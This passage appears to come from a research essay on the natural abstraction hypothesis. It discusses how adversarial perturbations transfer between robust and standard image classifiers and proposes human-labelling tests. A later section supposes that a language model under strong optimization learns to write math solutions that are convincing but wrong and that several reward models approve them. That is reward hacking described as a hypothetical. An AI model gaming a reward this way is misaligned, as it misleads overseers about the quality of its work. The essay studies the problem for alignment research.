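Robust networks are less accurate to begin with, so the fair comparison is down each column, where the targets are the same. The robust versions of the larger architectures classified only about 59% to 69% of unaltered photographs correctly. Changing the source from standard to robust networks lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points on robust targets, but by only 6 on standard targets.

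Awad and colleagues explain this by the features the networks use. In one example, they calculated which pixels contributed most to classifying an ostrich. In the robust network these were on the head, body and legs, and in the standard network they were on feather texture and patches of background. Robust networks that all use the body and legs will all fail when an attack disrupts those parts.

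This explanation fits two opposite readings of the result. Robust networks may share a weakness, so that a change people would ignore fools all of them, which would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Or the attack may have changed something that matters, so that the altered picture really does look less like an ostrich. That would support the hypothesis, because it would mean that the networks share features that people also use, and that moving those features takes a real change to the image.

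The second reading is plausible because the perturbations are large. Their limit of 16/255 is eight times the one Awad and colleagues used in training, and direct attacks with a limit of 5/255 had already cut every robust network's accuracy to below 13%. At 16/255, the perturbations may lower accuracy partly by degrading the image itself.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, make this criticism of the usual tests and use a limit of 4/255 instead. They also count only images that every network classified correctly before the attack. At 16/255, a simple attack on one robust network fooled four standard networks 78.5% of the time on average, while the same attack on a standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard networks 6.2% of the time. At 4/255, simple attacks transferred among four robust networks with different architectures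 5.8% of the time, and from the standard ResNet-50 to the other standard networks 2.8% of the time.

The remaining gap is small, but the percentages understate it because robust networks are harder to fool. Direct attacks on the four robust networks succeeded 14% to 42% of the time, averaging 30%, so transferred attacks did about a fifth as well as direct ones. The attack on the standard ResNet-50 fooled that network every time and the others almost never. Sharing an architecture made little difference. Attacks on the standard ResNet-50 fooled its robust version 0.4% of the time, and attacks on the robust version fooled the standard one 5.6% of the time.

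Wang and colleagues also compared the networks' sensitivity to individual pixels. For each pixel and colour, they recorded whether a small increase would raise the network's error, lower it or make almost no difference. The similarity between the resulting maps was near zero for standard networks and clearly positive for robust ones, whose sensitive pixels were concentrated on the object. Wang and colleagues interpret the similarity between robust networks as shared vulnerability, but networks that correctly used the ostrich's legs to recognize it would also produce maps like these.

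Human labels would show which of the two interpretations is right, but neither study collected any. Judges who have not seen the originals could name the object in each photograph when it is unaltered, when it is altered by an attack that fooled several robust networks, and when it is altered by random noise of the same size. If people misname the attacked images no more often than the noisy ones, the networks share a weakness. If people choose the same wrong class as the networks, the attack has changed something meaningful. The test should cover several perturbation limits, since the attack could easily exploit a shared weakness at 4/255 and make a meaningful change at 16/255.

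The same pair of judgements sorts the results of the dog search.

| Other networks classify the image as a dog | People recognize a dog | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The search found what the feature tracks |
| Yes | No | A fault that the networks share |
| No | No | A fault of the network that the search used |
| No | Yes | The other networks miss an unusual picture of a dog |

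The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that shared latents have fewer failures, counted as images in the second and third rows combined, than model-specific latents. If the objection is right, shared latents have as many failures as model-specific ones, but more of theirs are in the second row, where other networks can't detect them.

### A shared concept can be the wrong one

An experimenter could also be wrong about what a shared feature tracks, even if the feature itself has no fault. Suppose that "is a good answer" is a natural abstraction that many language models learn. "Looks like a good answer to people" is probably natural as well, because much of what people write is a reaction to how things appear, and a model needs a concept of appearances to predict those reactions. Both features would recur across models and hold up under optimization, and they would agree on most ordinary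 answers.

An experimenter who uses human ratings to choose between them will tend to pick the wrong one. Suppose raters approve any solution that looks convincing, and 100 solutions to math problems divide as follows.

| | Convincing | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong | 5 | 45 |

A perfect detector of convincing solutions agrees with the raters on all 100 solutions, while a perfect detector of correct solutions agrees on only 90. The experimenter would choose the first detector, and under light optimization it would look like a good choice, because 45 of the 50 convincing solutions are correct. Under stronger optimization, a language model can learn to write solutions that are convincing but wrong. Several separately trained reward models can then approve the same wrong solutions, even though each correctly measures the property its labels recorded.

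The text version of the experiment can test this objection if the property can be checked independently of how the text looks. The dog pictures cannot test it because an optimized image does not depict a real animal, so a picture only has to look like a dog to people to meet the experiment's requirements.

A model may represent "correct" and "convincing" with different strengths. During training, the update to a weight is proportional to the activation that feeds into it, so a new classifier learns fastest from whatever the model represents most strongly. If "correct" is much stronger than "convincing", a classifier trained on slightly wrong labels may still mainly learn "correct". Strength probably depends on how much of the training data requires the distinction. The training data includes a lot of text in which the difference between a diamond and a convincing imitation matters. For human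 values, the difference between good and apparently good is harder to learn, partly because people disagree about it.

A second reply is that sharedness is only needed to find candidate latents. If both concepts exist as separate latents, the experimenter can tell them apart using examples on which they disagree. In the table above, checking the answers to the ten solutions in the "correct but unconvincing" and "wrong but convincing" cells would completely separate the two detectors, because one gets all ten right and the other gets all ten wrong. Real latents are much less accurate, so the experimenter would need hundreds of such cases, which are hard to find because they are rare in ordinary data.

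A direct test would use mathematics problems with known answers and language models from several developers. The experimenter would pick one shared latent by its agreement with human raters and another by its accuracy on the solutions where raters and the answer key disagree. Each would then serve as a reward under equal optimization pressure, and the experimenter would check the resulting solutions against the answer key. If solutions stay correct under the second reward but become convincing and wrong under the first, the problem is in the labels, and shared latents remain useful to anyone who can get the right labels. If no shared latent separates correct from incorrect solutions among the disputed ones, or if accuracy falls under both rewards, the objection holds for that concept.

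Mathematics is the easy case because the answers can be checked. The experimenter could repeat the test on factual claims, which take longer to check, and then on advice whose results appear only months later. If the best shared latent becomes worse at each step at separating good answers from ones that only appear good, sharedness would be a weaker guide for the concepts where people most need one.
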